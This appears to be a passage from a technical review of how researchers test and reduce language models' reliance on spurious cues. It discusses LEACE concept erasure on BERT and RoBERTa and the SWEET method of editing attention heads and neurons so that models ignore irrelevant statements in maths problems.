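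BERT's final state has 768 numbers, and it probably encodes sentiment in several overlapping ways. Erasing eight cues could remove much of that information but leave enough for 72% accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava similarly attribute the drop in accuracy to the erasure destroying the broader representation of sentiment that the task depends on. Part of the drop could also come from the final layer, if they did not retrain it on the altered states.

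The result comes from one training run, but a simple control could test the explanation. Researchers could mark a random 18% of positive reviews and 4% of negative ones without changing the text. The mark would have the same odds ratio as the real cue, but the model could not rely on it. If erasing the mark caused a similar loss of accuracy, the original loss would be due to the cue's correlation with sentiment and not to the words.

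The same problem affects the cues in MNLI. Nine of the ten had passed the editing test on BERT, so it would be less surprising if erasing them had an effect. LEACE reduced BERT's accuracy on matched MNLI by about 15 points. On HANS, BERT's accuracy rose on non-entailed pairs but fell from 99.4% to about 72% on entailed pairs. We would expect both changes on HANS if the erasure had removed word overlap, but also if it had damaged the model's ability to recognise entailment.

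Erasing the cues with LEACE reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 80.1% to 62.6%, but RoBERTa's only from 84.3% to 82.3%. RoBERTa may rely less on the cues, or it may encode them more separately from the content, in which case LEACE could remove them with less damage.

Erasing a feature can improve a model's accuracy. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, erasure raised BERT's accuracy on the worst-performing group from 59.0% to 65.4%. But accuracy after erasure also depends on what else the method removes, so the change in accuracy does not directly measure how much the original model relied on the erased feature.

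### Locating reliance in individual components

Erasing a whole direction affects everything the model does with it. A narrower change is to alter only the components that contribute most to the direction. *SWEET* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this in language models that write out their reasoning before answering.

One study used maths problems with an irrelevant statement added. The statement doesn't change the correct answer, so a model that changes its answer may be relying on something it should ignore. For each model, the study selected up to 20 problems that the model solved in the original form but not with the added statement. The study then looked for differences in the internal states in two ways.

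For the token-level comparison, they gave the model the same written reasoning after both versions of the problem. They then averaged the differences between its internal states at the positions where its next-token predictions differed most. Because the reasoning was identical, these differences came from the problem statement. For the sequence-level comparison, they let the model write its own reasoning for each version and compared its internal states averaged over the whole response.

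Each comparison produced a direction, d, at every layer of the network. Fu and colleagues then calculated how much each attention head and neuron pushed the internal state along d. Attention heads combine information from different positions in the text, and the neurons are in the layers between them. If a head or neuron adds the vector c to the state, its contribution is the dot product d · c.

To suppress a component's contribution, they changed its output weights, W:

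W′ = (I − d dᵀ) W

Here I is the identity matrix and d has length 1. The change removes the part of the component's output that lies along d and leaves the rest. For example, if d is (1, 0), an output of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2).

Across five models and five sets of maths problems, average accuracy on problems with an irrelevant statement rose from 53.7% to 65.5%. Accuracy on the original problems rose from 65.2% to 67.2%. Fu and colleagues had found the directions using problems from only one of the five sets, so the improvement extended beyond the problems they had selected.

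The token-level change also had the effect we would expect if it targeted the irrelevant statements. It reduced the share of responses that repeated wording from those statements by 77.5%, compared with 0.6% for the sequence-level change. In a blind comparison of the reasoning before and after the token-level change, another language model judged that the edited model mixed in less irrelevant information in 51.6% of cases and more in 4.4%.

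This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because changing the components changed the behaviour. But the changes covered a quarter of the neurons that pushed in the token-level direction and all the attention heads that pushed in the sequence-level direction, so they do not isolate a small circuit responsible for the mistakes. The sequence-level change also shortened responses to the original problems, which suggests that it affected the models' reasoning more generally.

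A smaller gap between the two versions of the problems can partly reflect lower accuracy on the original problems. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the token-level change alone reduced the gap from 11.9% to 2.2% of accuracy on the original problems. Accuracy with irrelevant statements rose from 66.4% to 72.5%, but accuracy on the original problems fell from 75.4% to 74.1%.

The selection of problems leaves some uncertainty about what the directions represent. A model may change its answer after any change in wording, as Yang and colleagues found with paraphrased medical questions, and some of the 20 selected problems may reflect this general instability. Adding a relevant but redundant statement of the same length, such as a repetition of a condition already in the problem, would help identify them.

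Fu and colleagues found this reliance without an odds ratio. They started from problems where the added statement changed the model's answer, then looked for the components involved. For a cue in MNLI, the equivalent starting point would be pairs where a label-preserving edit changes BERT's prediction. If there were no such pairs, their procedure could not calculate a direction, however strongly the cue was associated with the label.
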